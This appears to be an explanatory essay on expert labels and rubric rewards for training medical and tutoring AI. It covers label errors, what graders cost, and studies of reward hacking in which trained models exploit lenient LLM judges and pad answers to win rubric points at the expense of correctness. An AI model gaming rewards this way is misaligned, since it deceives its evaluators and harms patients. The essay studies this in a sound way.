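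Medical reversals show how often doctors' experience has misled them. A *reversal* occurs when a randomised trial finds that an established practice is no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care, as with the drugs for extra heartbeats. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) covered *JAMA* and *The Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and *The New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017. Two reviewers classified each trial, and a third settled any remaining disagreement. The team then dropped 19 apparent reversals because a systematic review, which pools evidence from many studies, contradicted them. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* applied a similar method to cancer journals from 2009 to 2018.

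| Journals | Randomised trials | Trials of established practices | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| General medicine | 3,017 | 1,644 | 396 |
| Cancer | 1,542 | 495 | 64 |

Reversals made up 13% of all trials in the general journals and 4% in the cancer journals. Many of the other trials tested new treatments, on which doctors had not yet formed a settled view. Among trials of established practices, reversals made up 24% and 13%, respectively.

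Professional bodies supported some of these practices. For example, American and British colleges of obstetricians supported immediate delivery when a pregnant woman's waters broke after 34 weeks but before term, because of the risk of infection. A trial with more than 1,800 participants compared this with waiting. Infection rates in the babies were similar, at 2% and 3%, but babies delivered immediately had more trouble breathing.

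National stroke guidelines recommended compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs. In a trial with about 2,500 patients, around 10% had a clot with or without the stockings, and skin damage and other harm rose from 1% of patients without them to 5% with them. A doctor who put stockings on every patient would have seen about nine in ten avoid a clot, which looks like success, but could not have seen that about as many would have avoided one without stockings.

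These figures don't show that a quarter of medicine is wrong, because researchers tend to run trials on practices they doubt, and not on ones like setting a broken leg. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as established if doctors used it outside research at all, so some reversals contradicted what a minority of doctors did rather than a consensus. Systematic reviews confirmed only 209 of the 396 reversals, and the others had an inconclusive review or none.

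At least one classification is questionable. The list includes yearly breast screening for women in their forties because of a trial in which the relative risk of dying from breast cancer was 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 1.04. That result is compatible with a 34% reduction in breast cancer deaths, so it doesn't show that screening fails.

Doctors also discovered these errors themselves by running the trials. This is a reason to trust medicine to correct itself over time, but a system trained on labels from 2005 would have learned the practices before anyone corrected them.

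### Picking out effective teachers

The most direct evidence that experts can agree and be wrong comes from education. *Do we know a successful teacher when we see one* (2011), by Strong and others, reports three experiments in which judges rated teachers. The researchers already knew how well each teacher raised pupils' test scores. Each experiment gave the judges more favourable conditions than the last. In all three, the judges agreed strongly with one another but, whatever their experience, were poor at identifying the effective teachers.

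The judges may have all responded to something they could see, such as fluent delivery, that has little to do with learning. The Harvard physics students made a similar mistake about their own lectures. *Bias in Teacher Observations, As Well* (2016), a blog post, describes research in which observers also gave higher scores to teachers whose pupils had arrived with better marks. Two observers in the same room see the same able pupils, so they can agree on a score that credits the teacher for the pupils' ability.

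Defenders of the judges can question the test scores. Researchers usually measure a teacher's effectiveness by *value added*, an estimate of how much more the pupils' scores rose than expected from their earlier results and backgrounds. In *What Does It Mean to Be Ranked a "High" or "Low" Value-Added Teacher*, Blazar, Litke and Barmore used data from four urban school districts and found that a teacher's value-added category could change depending on whether they compared teachers within one district or across all four. A judge may also value things that test scores don't cover, such as whether pupils enjoy the subject. These objections weaken the conclusion that the judges were wrong about good teaching in general, but not the conclusion that the judges' scores would be a poor reward for a system meant to raise test results.

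Other observers have done better. Rockoff and Speroni (2011) studied experienced educators who worked with new teachers and evaluated them throughout the school year. Their evaluations predicted the test results of the teachers' later pupils. When the researchers used both the evaluations and the teachers' value-added estimates, each still predicted later results. These evaluators may have succeeded where the judges failed because they had months to see how a teacher planned lessons and responded to advice.

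How well observers' judgements predict effectiveness also depends on the questions they answer. In the 2011 experiments, some items about specific teaching behaviour predicted effectiveness, although the judges' overall ratings did not. Gargani and Strong (2014) write in *Can We Identify a Successful Teacher Better, Faster, and Cheaper* that most observation instruments measure how far teachers meet a set of professional standards. A high score shows that a lesson meets those standards, but researchers still have to test whether pupils learn more in such lessons.

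### Experts against simple formulas

Psychologists have compared experts with formulas since the 1950s. According to Kahneman and Klein, this work began with Paul Meehl's 1954 review of about 20 studies. In most of them, clinical psychologists predicted outcomes such as success in education or a return to crime, and a simple statistical formula predicted the same outcomes from part of the information the psychologists had. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study.

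Grove and colleagues (2000) later reviewed 136 such comparisons, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine. Formulas did better in 63 and experts in 8, with no clear difference in 65. Formulas had a large advantage on some tasks, including predicting suicide attempts and diagnosing throat infections.

Kahneman and Klein reject the conclusion that experts are incompetent. In most of these tasks the outcome was hard to predict, the formulas were often wrong too, and no study found clinicians missing an obvious and highly informative sign. The formulas did better largely because they used weak signs consistently. A formula is also limited to the information its designers included. One that predicts exam results from past marks can't take account of a pupil whose mother died last week, but a teacher can.

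These studies are also indirect evidence about the expert labels that matter most. A formula of this kind and a fair comparison with experts both need a measurable outcome and many similar cases. Developers need expert labels mainly where they have no measure of the outcome, so the comparison can't be made there.

A 1970 experiment by Lewis Goldberg bears closely on reward models. Goldberg had 29 clinicians use personality test results to classify 861 patients as psychotic or neurotic. Others had independently classified the same patients. He then built a statistical model of each clinician to predict their judgements from the patients' scores on 11 scales. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. A model applies the clinician's usual weights in every case, which the clinician does not always do.

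A reward model could likewise be more accurate than the physicians whose labels it learned from. But if a clinician consistently gave too much weight to one scale, a model of that clinician would too.

### What experts can put into a label

Experts who have learned from experience may be unable to report what they know. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could recognise a dangerous infection before blood tests confirmed it, but at first could not explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular babies and identified the signs they used. Some of these signs were not in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. If a developer had asked these nurses to label short written cases, the cases might have left out those signs. The labels would then have been worse than the nurses' judgement at the bedside.

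Asking experts how sure they are is a poor way to tell whether they are right. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt he could predict how each would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt he understood each candidate. He and Klein conclude that confidence often reflects how well the available information fits together, even when that information is weak.

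### Random and systematic errors in labels

Training can tolerate many mistakes in labels if they are random. Suppose that a share q of a system's answers of some type deserve a pass, and that graders give the wrong label with probability e, whatever the answer. They will correctly pass q(1 − e) of the answers and wrongly pass (1 − q)e of them, so the expected share of passes is

q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e = (1 − 2e)q + e

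If e is below one half, 1 − 2e is positive, so the type of answer with the higher q still gets more passes. For example, if 90% of one type and 60% of another deserve to pass and graders make mistakes 20% of the time, the expected pass rates are 74% and 56%. The gap has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 18, and a developer would need nearly four times as many labels to detect it with the same confidence.

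The ranking can reverse if the error rate depends on the answer. Suppose long answers are tiring to check, so graders mislabel 25% of them but only 5% of short ones. If 90% of the long answers and 80% of the short ones deserve to pass, the formula gives pass rates of 70% and 77%. Training would then favour the short answers, although they are worse and the graders have no preference for them.

Errors that all go in the same direction are even more dangerous. Suppose graders judge cautious answers correctly but, swayed by a confident tone, pass half of the confident answers that should fail. If 70% of the cautious answers and 60% of the confident ones should pass, the graders will pass 70% of the cautious answers but 80% of the confident ones.

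If a system starts with equal numbers of each, 75% of its answers pass and 65% deserve to. Training on these labels will push it towards the confident tone. Once all its answers are confident, 80% pass but only 60% deserve to. The share of wrong labels has doubled from 10% to 20% because training has moved the system towards the answers that graders get wrong. Training can't exploit random errors in this way because they don't depend on an answer's tone.

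Adding graders helps when their mistakes are independent, but not when they all make the same ones. If three graders each make independent mistakes 20% of the time, their majority is wrong only about 10% of the time. If all three wrongly accept the same confident answers, the majority is wrong as often as any one of them. The developer might then take their high agreement as evidence that the labels are sound.

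### Guidelines or physicians' opinions

One of the main criticisms of HealthBench, whose rubrics come from physicians, is that those physicians may share the same errors. Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, argue that relying on expert opinion instead of strong clinical evidence could build regional biases and physicians' personal habits into the scores. They are particularly concerned about African countries, because guidelines there may differ from those elsewhere and the benchmark has few questions on neglected tropical diseases. They propose basing rewards on clinical guidelines, recording which version applies, and giving more weight to recommendations with better evidence.

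The proposal would help where good trials have settled a question. A physician who still believed in compression stockings after a stroke could no longer reward a system for recommending them once the guideline had changed. But the guideline recommended the stockings before the trial, so a reward based on it then would have had the same error. Guidelines also differ between places and dates. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) builds test cases from these differences by comparing older editions of the clinical reference BMJ Best Practice with current ones, and its American edition with its international one.

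Many cases also fall outside any guideline, for example when a patient has two diseases and treating one makes the other worse. Mutisya and colleagues include rules for overriding a guideline when the context requires it, but someone has to judge when it does. *GAPS* (2025), another medical benchmark, uses an automated agent that looks for guidelines first, then for reviews and trials, and labels its recommendation low-certainty if the evidence is weak. That is more honest than inventing a firm answer, but it doesn't settle what the patient should do.

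Physicians can also agree about an answer when the medical question is open, as Borgohain and Mariathas found with HealthBench, and in those cases the physicians' agreement can't show which treatment works.

A criterion can cite a guideline without following it. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a neurologist's question about preventing a second stroke. A rubric written by a language model cited guidelines from 2022 and rewarded answers that recommended overlapping warfarin, an older blood thinner, with newer ones. The relevant guidelines, from 2021 and 2023, recommend switching directly in most such patients. The benchmark's original rubric was correct on this point, and later rounds of the automated method corrected the error.

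Developers can combine the two approaches by recording the basis of each criterion, whether a trial, a particular edition of a guideline or a physician's own judgement. When a new trial overturns a practice, they can find and correct the labels that depended on that practice before training again.

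## What expert judgements cost

Grading a medical answer takes a qualified person's time, and developers compete for that time with hospitals and private practices. The price affects how many labels developers buy, and how carefully experts work depends partly on how they are paid.

### What experts earn

AI developers often hire experts through brokers. One of the largest is Mercor, which began as a recruitment company and has supplied specialists to OpenAI and Anthropic. Most published figures on pay come from the brokers. In CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*, Mercor puts its average pay at $105 an hour. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report, cites a figure of $111 from Mercor's website and says the company advertises $110 to $250 for physicians. One listing offered up to $350 for psychiatric expertise, while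 general reviewers get $50.

Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, claims that AI companies want three to four times as much expert work as he can supply. He has a commercial reason to say so, but demand does seem to have grown quickly. Foody said that Mercor was paying its experts more than $1 million a day, according to Gold's CNN report from early 2026, *This doctor is training AI to do her job*. By August the company's figure was more than $4 million a day for 30,000 contractors, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $133 each a day, or little more than an hour's work at the average rate, so an advertised hourly rate is a poor guide to what someone will earn in a month.

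Rates also differ greatly between platforms. In the four weeks to 4 December 2026, median advertised rates for medicine and nursing ranged from $37 an hour at Invisible to $180 at Handshake AI, according to *The AI Training Rate Card* from the commercial job board AITraining.jobs. This category combines doctors with nurses, and the platforms may recruit in different countries, so the same physician wouldn't necessarily earn five times as much by switching. Most people who train AI systems earn far less than these experts. According to figures from the payroll company Deel, cited in ITPro's *Global demand for this one AI role has skyrocketed 283%*, 30% of them earn $15 to $20 an hour and only 6% earn more than $100.

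Rates for schoolteachers are much harder to find. A CBS News list of the kinds of people AI companies want includes air traffic controllers and improv actors, but not teachers.

### One training run

Suppose a developer trains a model to give medical advice over 300 steps. At each step the model answers 64 questions eight times each, for a total of 300 × 64 × 8 = 153,600 answers. If physicians earning $150 an hour take five minutes to grade each answer, each grade costs $12.50 and grading the whole run costs about $1.9 million. Grading a similar run for a tutoring system would cost $640,000 if teachers accepted the $50 an hour that Mercor pays general reviewers.

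Clients pay the broker's share on top of what the experts receive. Dagens PS reports that Mercor's gross revenue passed $2 billion a year in June 2026, and the $4 million a day paid to experts is about $1.5 billion a year. If the two figures are comparable, clients pay roughly $1.37 for every dollar an expert receives, which would raise the cost of the medical run to about $2.6 million.

Real runs can be larger. Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Compute as Teacher*, trained small language models for up to 1,000 steps, with eight answers to each question and a batch size of 256. Even if the batch size refers to answers rather than questions, a 1,000-step run would produce 256,000 answers, and labelling them would cost $3.2 million.

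The delay may be a bigger obstacle than the cost. The model can't learn from a step until someone has graded its answers, and each step in the 300-step run produces 512 answers, which take about 43 hours to grade. To finish each step within an hour, 43 physicians would have to grade at the same time for each of the 300 steps.

Developers therefore prefer to buy judgements they can reuse. A physician can write a rubric for each question, and an LLM judge can then apply it to every answer. Suppose the developer has 5,000 questions, the number of conversations in HealthBench, and each rubric takes half an hour to write. The rubrics would cost $375,000. Grading eight answers by hand takes 40 minutes, only slightly longer than writing one rubric, so the saving comes mostly from reuse. Each question comes up about four times in a run, and the rubric takes no more of the physicians' time on later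 visits or in later runs.

Training a reward model is another way to reuse judgements. If physicians compare 10,000 pairs of answers and spend ten minutes on each pair, the labels cost $250,000, and the model can then score any number of new answers, each within seconds.

### Labels bought before the policy changed

Training changes a model's answers, so labels bought at the start may describe answers the model no longer gives. A physician's label for one answer can't be transferred to a different answer. A reward model can score the new answer, but it has to extrapolate from the answers physicians labelled.

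If the early answers contained zero to three warnings about side effects, and physicians usually preferred the ones with more, the reward model may learn that every extra warning improves an answer. Training would then produce answers with fifteen warnings, which patients would find frightening or useless. No physician compared an answer with fifteen warnings to one with three, so the labels contain no evidence that extra warnings eventually stop helping.

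Rubrics last longer because the physician writes them for the question. But the physician has to anticipate what might go wrong, and a later policy can make mistakes the rubric doesn't cover.

Questions also stop being useful for training once a model reliably answers them. Mercor's experts write cases that the current model gets wrong, then correct its answer. Dagens PS describes a mathematician, Bogdan Grechuk, who does similar work for the data company Surge AI. He writes problems that he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then sees the latest ChatGPT solve them in half an hour.

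A developer can limit the damage by buying a few new labels during training. If physicians grade a random sample of 200 answers after every 50 steps, the six samples cost $15,000. If the reward model's scores keep rising while the physicians' marks don't, the developer should stop and collect new comparisons.

### How many graders each answer needs

The $1.9 million pays for one opinion on each answer. When clinicians rated answers in MedHELM, a single rating had a reliability of only 0.43. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average of k graders from the reliability r of one:

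r_k = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

The formula works because averaging k graders' scores preserves the differences between answers and divides the variance of the graders' independent errors by k. With r = 0.43, differences between answers account for 0.43 of the variance in one grader's scores, and everything else accounts for 0.57. Averaging six graders reduces the 0.57 to 0.57/6 = 0.095, so the reliability is 0.43/(0.43 + 0.095), or 0.82. Five graders would give 0.79, so reaching 0.8 takes six.

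| Graders per answer | Reliability of their average | Cost of labels for the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | $1.9 million |
| 2 | 0.60 | $3.8 million |
| 3 | 0.69 | $5.8 million |
| 6 | 0.82 | $11.5 million |
| 12 | 0.90 | $23.0 million |

The second grader adds 0.17, while the last six together add only 0.08. The formula also assumes that graders make independent errors. Averaging does not remove a bias they share, such as the essay markers' liking for neat handwriting, and a shared bias even raises r.

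Grading more answers once can be a better use of a budget than grading fewer answers several times. Suppose a developer can afford 600 labels and wants to estimate how good a model's answers are on average. Grading 600 answers once gives an estimate with about a third of the variance that comes from grading 100 answers six times, because the answers differ so much. Training is similar, since random errors tend to cancel over thousands of answers. Having several graders per answer is more useful when a single answer matters, for example when it will serve as the standard for judging others.

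### Time limits and unpaid work

All these calculations assume that an expert paid for five minutes spends them reading carefully. Reports from workers cast doubt on this. Bianet, a Turkish news site, interviewed a communications expert it calls Victoria. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and she wasn't paid for tasks that ran over. The workforce tripled, and she went from billing twenty hours a week to three hours in her last two weeks. She couldn't bill the time she spent waiting for tasks. The grading rubrics kept changing, and team leaders rarely answered questions about them.

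Her experience doesn't seem unusual. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) cites the journalist Josh Dzieza, who interviewed more than 30 such workers. Almost all described growing demands, less time per task and falling pay. One designer earned $21 an hour labelling videos until her project ended. Days later, the same work reappeared under another name at $16 an hour. Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, advertises up to $180 an hour for American physicians, but its terms let it withhold pay during an investigation and close an account without notice.

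Some of these complaints have led to lawsuits. Scale AI and other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and expenses, while denying that they broke the law. A Texas lawsuit alleges that Mercor wrongly treats doctors, lawyers and engineers as independent contractors and deducted hours before paying them. These reports cover working conditions in general more than those of physicians, and none of them measures whether the labels got worse. Dagens PS, by contrast, quotes a physician, Arshom Foroutan, who says his hourly pay from Mercor matches his pay as a doctor.

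### How pay affects the labels

Suppose a broker pays $12.50 for each graded answer. A physician who takes five minutes per answer earns $150 an hour. One who skims the answer in half that time earns $300, and one who spends fifteen minutes checking an unfamiliar drug interaction earns $50. Paying per answer therefore gives the most careful graders the lowest hourly pay, and they lose the most on the answers that most need an expert.

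Under a strict time limit, a grader who can't check a dose may judge the answer by its tone, or skip the case if the platform allows it. Judging by tone leads to more labelling errors on long or difficult answers, and skipping leaves too few difficult cases in the data.

Paying by the hour removes the reason to rush, but gives people a reason to work slowly. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to critique AI, which a company spokeswoman said some had done. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) describes contractors who reportedly lost their jobs training OpenAI's models because they had used AI. When contractors do this, the developer pays an expert's rate for a chatbot's output, and the chatbot may make the same mistakes as the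 model being trained.

Fear of dismissal can also distort labels. Bianet reported that workers told one another they might lose their place over a single poorly rated task. A worker who believes this has a reason to give the label a reviewer expects, even if the worker thinks it is wrong. Agreement between graders would then rise without the labels becoming more accurate.

Brokers also influence the labels by choosing the graders. Mercor says it accepts only 1% to 2% of applicants, after an AI system interviews them by video. Bianet reports that such interviews assess the pace and clarity of a candidate's speech as well as the content of the answers. An excellent diagnostician may speak hesitantly, so a low acceptance rate doesn't show that the people accepted are good graders. A better test would have applicants grade answers whose quality is already known.

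### Rubrics written by models

Experts are expensive and slow, so developers would like models to write the rubrics too. Jayalath and colleagues tested this on HealthBench. For each question, the model being trained wrote eight answers, and a frozen copy of the original model merged them into one. The frozen copy then turned the merged answer into at least five yes-or-no criteria, such as whether an answer recommends seeing a doctor. GPT-4o checked each answer against the criteria, and each answer's reward was the share of criteria it met.

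The researchers also trained the same models with the physicians' rubrics. They then used physicians' rubrics to score all the models on 500 conversations they had held back.

| Model | Before training | Trained on its own rubrics | Trained on physicians' rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

The model-written rubrics did at least as well on two of the three models and slightly worse on the third, though that difference is small enough to be chance. This is a strong result for a method that uses no physician time during training. But these were small models with much room to improve, and GPT-4o was the judge in both training and testing, so some of the gain may reflect GPT-4o's preferences. If all eight answers omit the same danger, the rubric will probably omit it too.

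In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that LLM judges were much more accurate with human-written rubrics than with their own. The researchers collected 1,147 pairs of answers to questions in areas such as coding, science and general conversation, and asked the judges to pick the better answer. Seven judges were right 47% to 60% of the time with rubrics they had written themselves, when guessing would give 50%. With human rubrics, the same judges were right 73% to 85% of the time. Generating more rubrics didn't help. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32.

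The rubrics that models wrote often missed what mattered most. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewarded asking for the rate, while the model's rubric rewarded assuming 3% and calculating a total. Missing details like this also led HealthBench's physicians to disagree.

The two studies are compatible. Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or sounded more confident, so the gap on ordinary answers is probably smaller. Zhang's judges also wrote their rubrics from the question alone. When Jayalath and colleagues had Llama do the same, without the merged answer, its score fell from 0.38 to 0.34. A rubric that often scores the worse answer higher in difficult pairs can still improve a weak model, because a weak model gains from learning even the obvious criteria.

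A cheaper compromise is to have a model draft each rubric and a physician correct it. If that takes ten minutes instead of thirty, 5,000 rubrics cost $125,000 instead of $375,000. But physicians may approve the model's criteria without noticing what is missing. The automated methods in RubricBench recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria. To reduce this risk, physicians could write down the two or three most important criteria before they see the draft. In RubricBench, Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 75% of the time with just two human criteria per question, compared with 58% with a full rubric it wrote itself. Those questions weren't medical, so a developer should first compare the two kinds of rubric on a few hundred cases that physicians have already graded.

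## Rubrics as rewards and how training exploits them

A rubric replaces one hard question, how good an answer is, with a dozen easier ones, such as whether the answer tells the patient to see a doctor. An LLM judge can mark the answer on each criterion, and training can then make high-scoring answers more likely. But an answer can score higher while becoming worse. This is a form of *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without improving the quality it stands for. It can happen without any intention to cheat, because training reinforces whatever scored well, regardless of why.

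### Scoring two answers by hand

Suppose a parent writes that their six-week-old daughter has a temperature of 38.5°C and asks what to do. A baby that young needs an urgent examination, because the fever may come from a serious infection. The model being trained writes several answers, including these two:

- Answer A: "Take her to hospital now. At six weeks, a fever can mean a serious infection."
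- Answer B: "Babies often run a temperature. Keep feeding her, and see a doctor if it lasts until tomorrow."

Gunjal and colleagues built training sets in which a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. They gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, and phrased pitfalls so that an answer earns the points by avoiding the mistake. A short rubric of this kind for the parent's question might give the following marks.

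| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to have the baby examined at once (essential) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Explains that a fever at this age can mean a serious infection (important) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Lists signs that call for an ambulance (important) | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Advises the parent to keep feeding her (optional) | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Avoids recommending medicine without a doctor's advice (pitfall) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
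| Total | 3.6 | 2.6 | 1.2 |

The reward is the share of the available points:

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets it and 0 if not. Answer A earns 2.6/3.6 = 0.72 and answer B earns 0.33.

The training procedure then has to turn these rewards into changes in the model. The studies below that train medical models all use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which compares each answer with the others that the model wrote to the same question. Each answer gets an *advantage*:

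advantage = (r − m) / s

where m is the average reward in the group and s is its standard deviation. If two of eight answers score 0.72 and six score 0.33, m is 0.43 and s is 0.18. The two better answers get an advantage of +1.62 and the other six get −0.54. The procedure makes every word of the two better answers more likely and every word of the others less likely, with a limit on how far one step can change the model. Then it moves on to the next questions.

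This is crude in the same way as the match game, because training makes the whole of a high-scoring answer more likely, including any false sentences in it.

Comparing answers within a group keeps the model from being rewarded just because a question was easy, but it only works if the answers' scores differ. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of a pass-or-fail reward and a model that succeeds 10% of the time. In 43% of groups of eight (0.9⁸ + 0.1⁸), the answers all fail or all succeed, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Rubrics give partial credit, so ties are rarer.

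Dividing by s also magnifies small differences. If the eight answers were equally good except that two mentioned feeding, those two would get +1.62, the same as for sending the baby to hospital. A trivial criterion, or a single mistake by the judge, can therefore determine which answers the model learns from.

### What rubric training has gained

Gunjal and colleagues compared training on rubrics with the simplest alternative, training on plain marks from 1 to 10. Rubrics gave relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. In the best version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark instead of adding up marks for each criterion.

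In a separate experiment on HealthBench questions, the reference answers behind the rubrics alone accounted for about two thirds of the improvement. Training on plain marks led to a score of 23.9%. Letting the judge see a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%, and giving the judge a rubric written from the reference answer raised it to 35.9%. GPT-4o-mini was the judge both in training and on HealthBench, so the HealthBench gain could partly reflect its mistakes. The multiple-choice gain is smaller but harder to attribute to those mistakes.

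*ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger improvement. For each of 5,166 questions, three language models independently proposed 20 to 30 criteria, and a fourth kept only those that all three supported. The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, for three passes through the questions. The table compares it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the three models that proposed the criteria.

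| Test | Before training | After training | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard (difficult HealthBench cases, marked with rubrics) | 6.3 | 39.0 | 16.0 |
| MedMCQA (medical exam questions) | 57.5 | 59.1 | 84.1 |
| PubMedQA (yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts) | 76.4 | 71.8 | 73.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.0 | 59.4 | 53.7 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 87.3 | 74.7 | 93.7 |

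The trained model scores more than twice as high as Gemini on HealthBench-Hard but 25 points lower on medical exam questions. The rubric score evidently depends heavily on what an answer covers and how it is written, and a small model can learn both without learning much medicine. The model also improved on GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key, and this shows that the training did more than teach it to score well with a judge. But the training also made the model worse at two things that a program can check, which HealthBench-Hard alone would not have shown.

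### Mistakes by the judge

The most direct form of reward hacking exploits a judge that gives undeserved credit. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with two judges of different quality. They checked both judges against a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which marked the same answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training. On the original model's medical answers, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria and wrongly gave credit on 10%. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% and wrongly gave credit on 5%.

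Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria for which the model had just started to earn credit and counted how many of these new credits all three panel members rejected.

| Subject | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the new credit the judge gave the model was wrong in the panel's view. As with the graders described earlier who favour a confident tone, training moves the model towards answers that the judge gets wrong. Part of the rise in the share of wrong credit would have happened anyway, because the judge's ordinary errors make up more of the new credit as real improvements run out. But the weak judge's reward kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off, so wrong credits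 must have been accumulating.

A separate test on HealthBench supports this. The model trained with the weak judge improved until step 200, then lost a quarter of that gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify more than 53,000 wrongly awarded credits. In 36% of cases, the criterion asked for several things and the judge gave credit even though the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited the answer with something it hadn't stated. In the remaining 29%, the judge accepted something merely related to the criterion. An example would be accepting "see a doctor if it lasts" for "have her examined at once". The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but about one-seventh as often.

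In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested more directly whether judges check for the required content. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. In one example, a patient asked how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and the rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The answer received credit even though it only mentioned that guidelines differ between regions.

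Stopping training in time limits the damage, but the training reward keeps rising, so it doesn't show when to stop. A developer could use a panel of stronger models to check each stage. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a cheaper signal that needs no outside judge. They give the model the rubric and have it write answers, then measure how much the probability it assigns to those answers drops when the rubric is removed. This drop shrinks while the model is learning what the rubric requires. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking midway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

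### Faults the rubric doesn't mention

Even a perfect judge would not solve the problem, because an answer can meet the criteria and still be bad in ways the rubric doesn't cover. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel members compare answers from the original model and the medical model trained with the strong judge. The panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without seeing the rubric.

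The panel also rated particular qualities of the answers on a scale from 1 to 7. The trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

The researchers attribute this to rubrics mostly rewarding what an answer includes. They classified almost 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that an answer meets by containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading. Only 8.6% went to criteria about being correct or leaving something out. After training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met of criteria about correctness or omission fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. A physician can list five facts that belong in an answer, but listing every way in which an answer could mislead is much harder. HealthBench's physicians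 did somewhat better, but 76% of the weight in their rubrics still rewards inclusion.

This evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't train a model on rubrics that gave errors more weight to see whether the problem went away.

### Advice that buys back lost points

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal and offers a different explanation, which is that the fault lies in adding the points up. Consider a longer version of answer B:

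- Answer C: "Babies often run a temperature, though a fever at this age can mean a serious infection. Keep feeding her, and see a doctor if it lasts until tomorrow. Call an ambulance if she has trouble breathing or won't wake up."

Answer C still tells the parent to wait until tomorrow, but it gets 0.7 points for mentioning infection, 0.7 for the warning signs, 0.3 for feeding and 0.9 for not recommending medicine. Its total is 2.6, the same as answer A, which sends the baby to hospital. If the rubric had one more optional criterion, C could score higher than A.

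Training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics raised its *coverage* score from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its *appropriateness* score from 54.1 to 26.0. Coverage is the model's score on the criteria that HealthBench's physicians wrote for each particular question. Appropriateness is its score on the physicians' shared criteria, such as whether the answer states clearly that the patient needs emergency care. Given the question "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both shared criteria for the case.

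They could see the incentive before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how much the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending a needless and risky test raised it by 0.3, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about 1 point, so the effects of the needless test and the deleted advice are no bigger than noise. Replacing the key recommendation with the name of a relevant disease would therefore raise a model's reward substantially.

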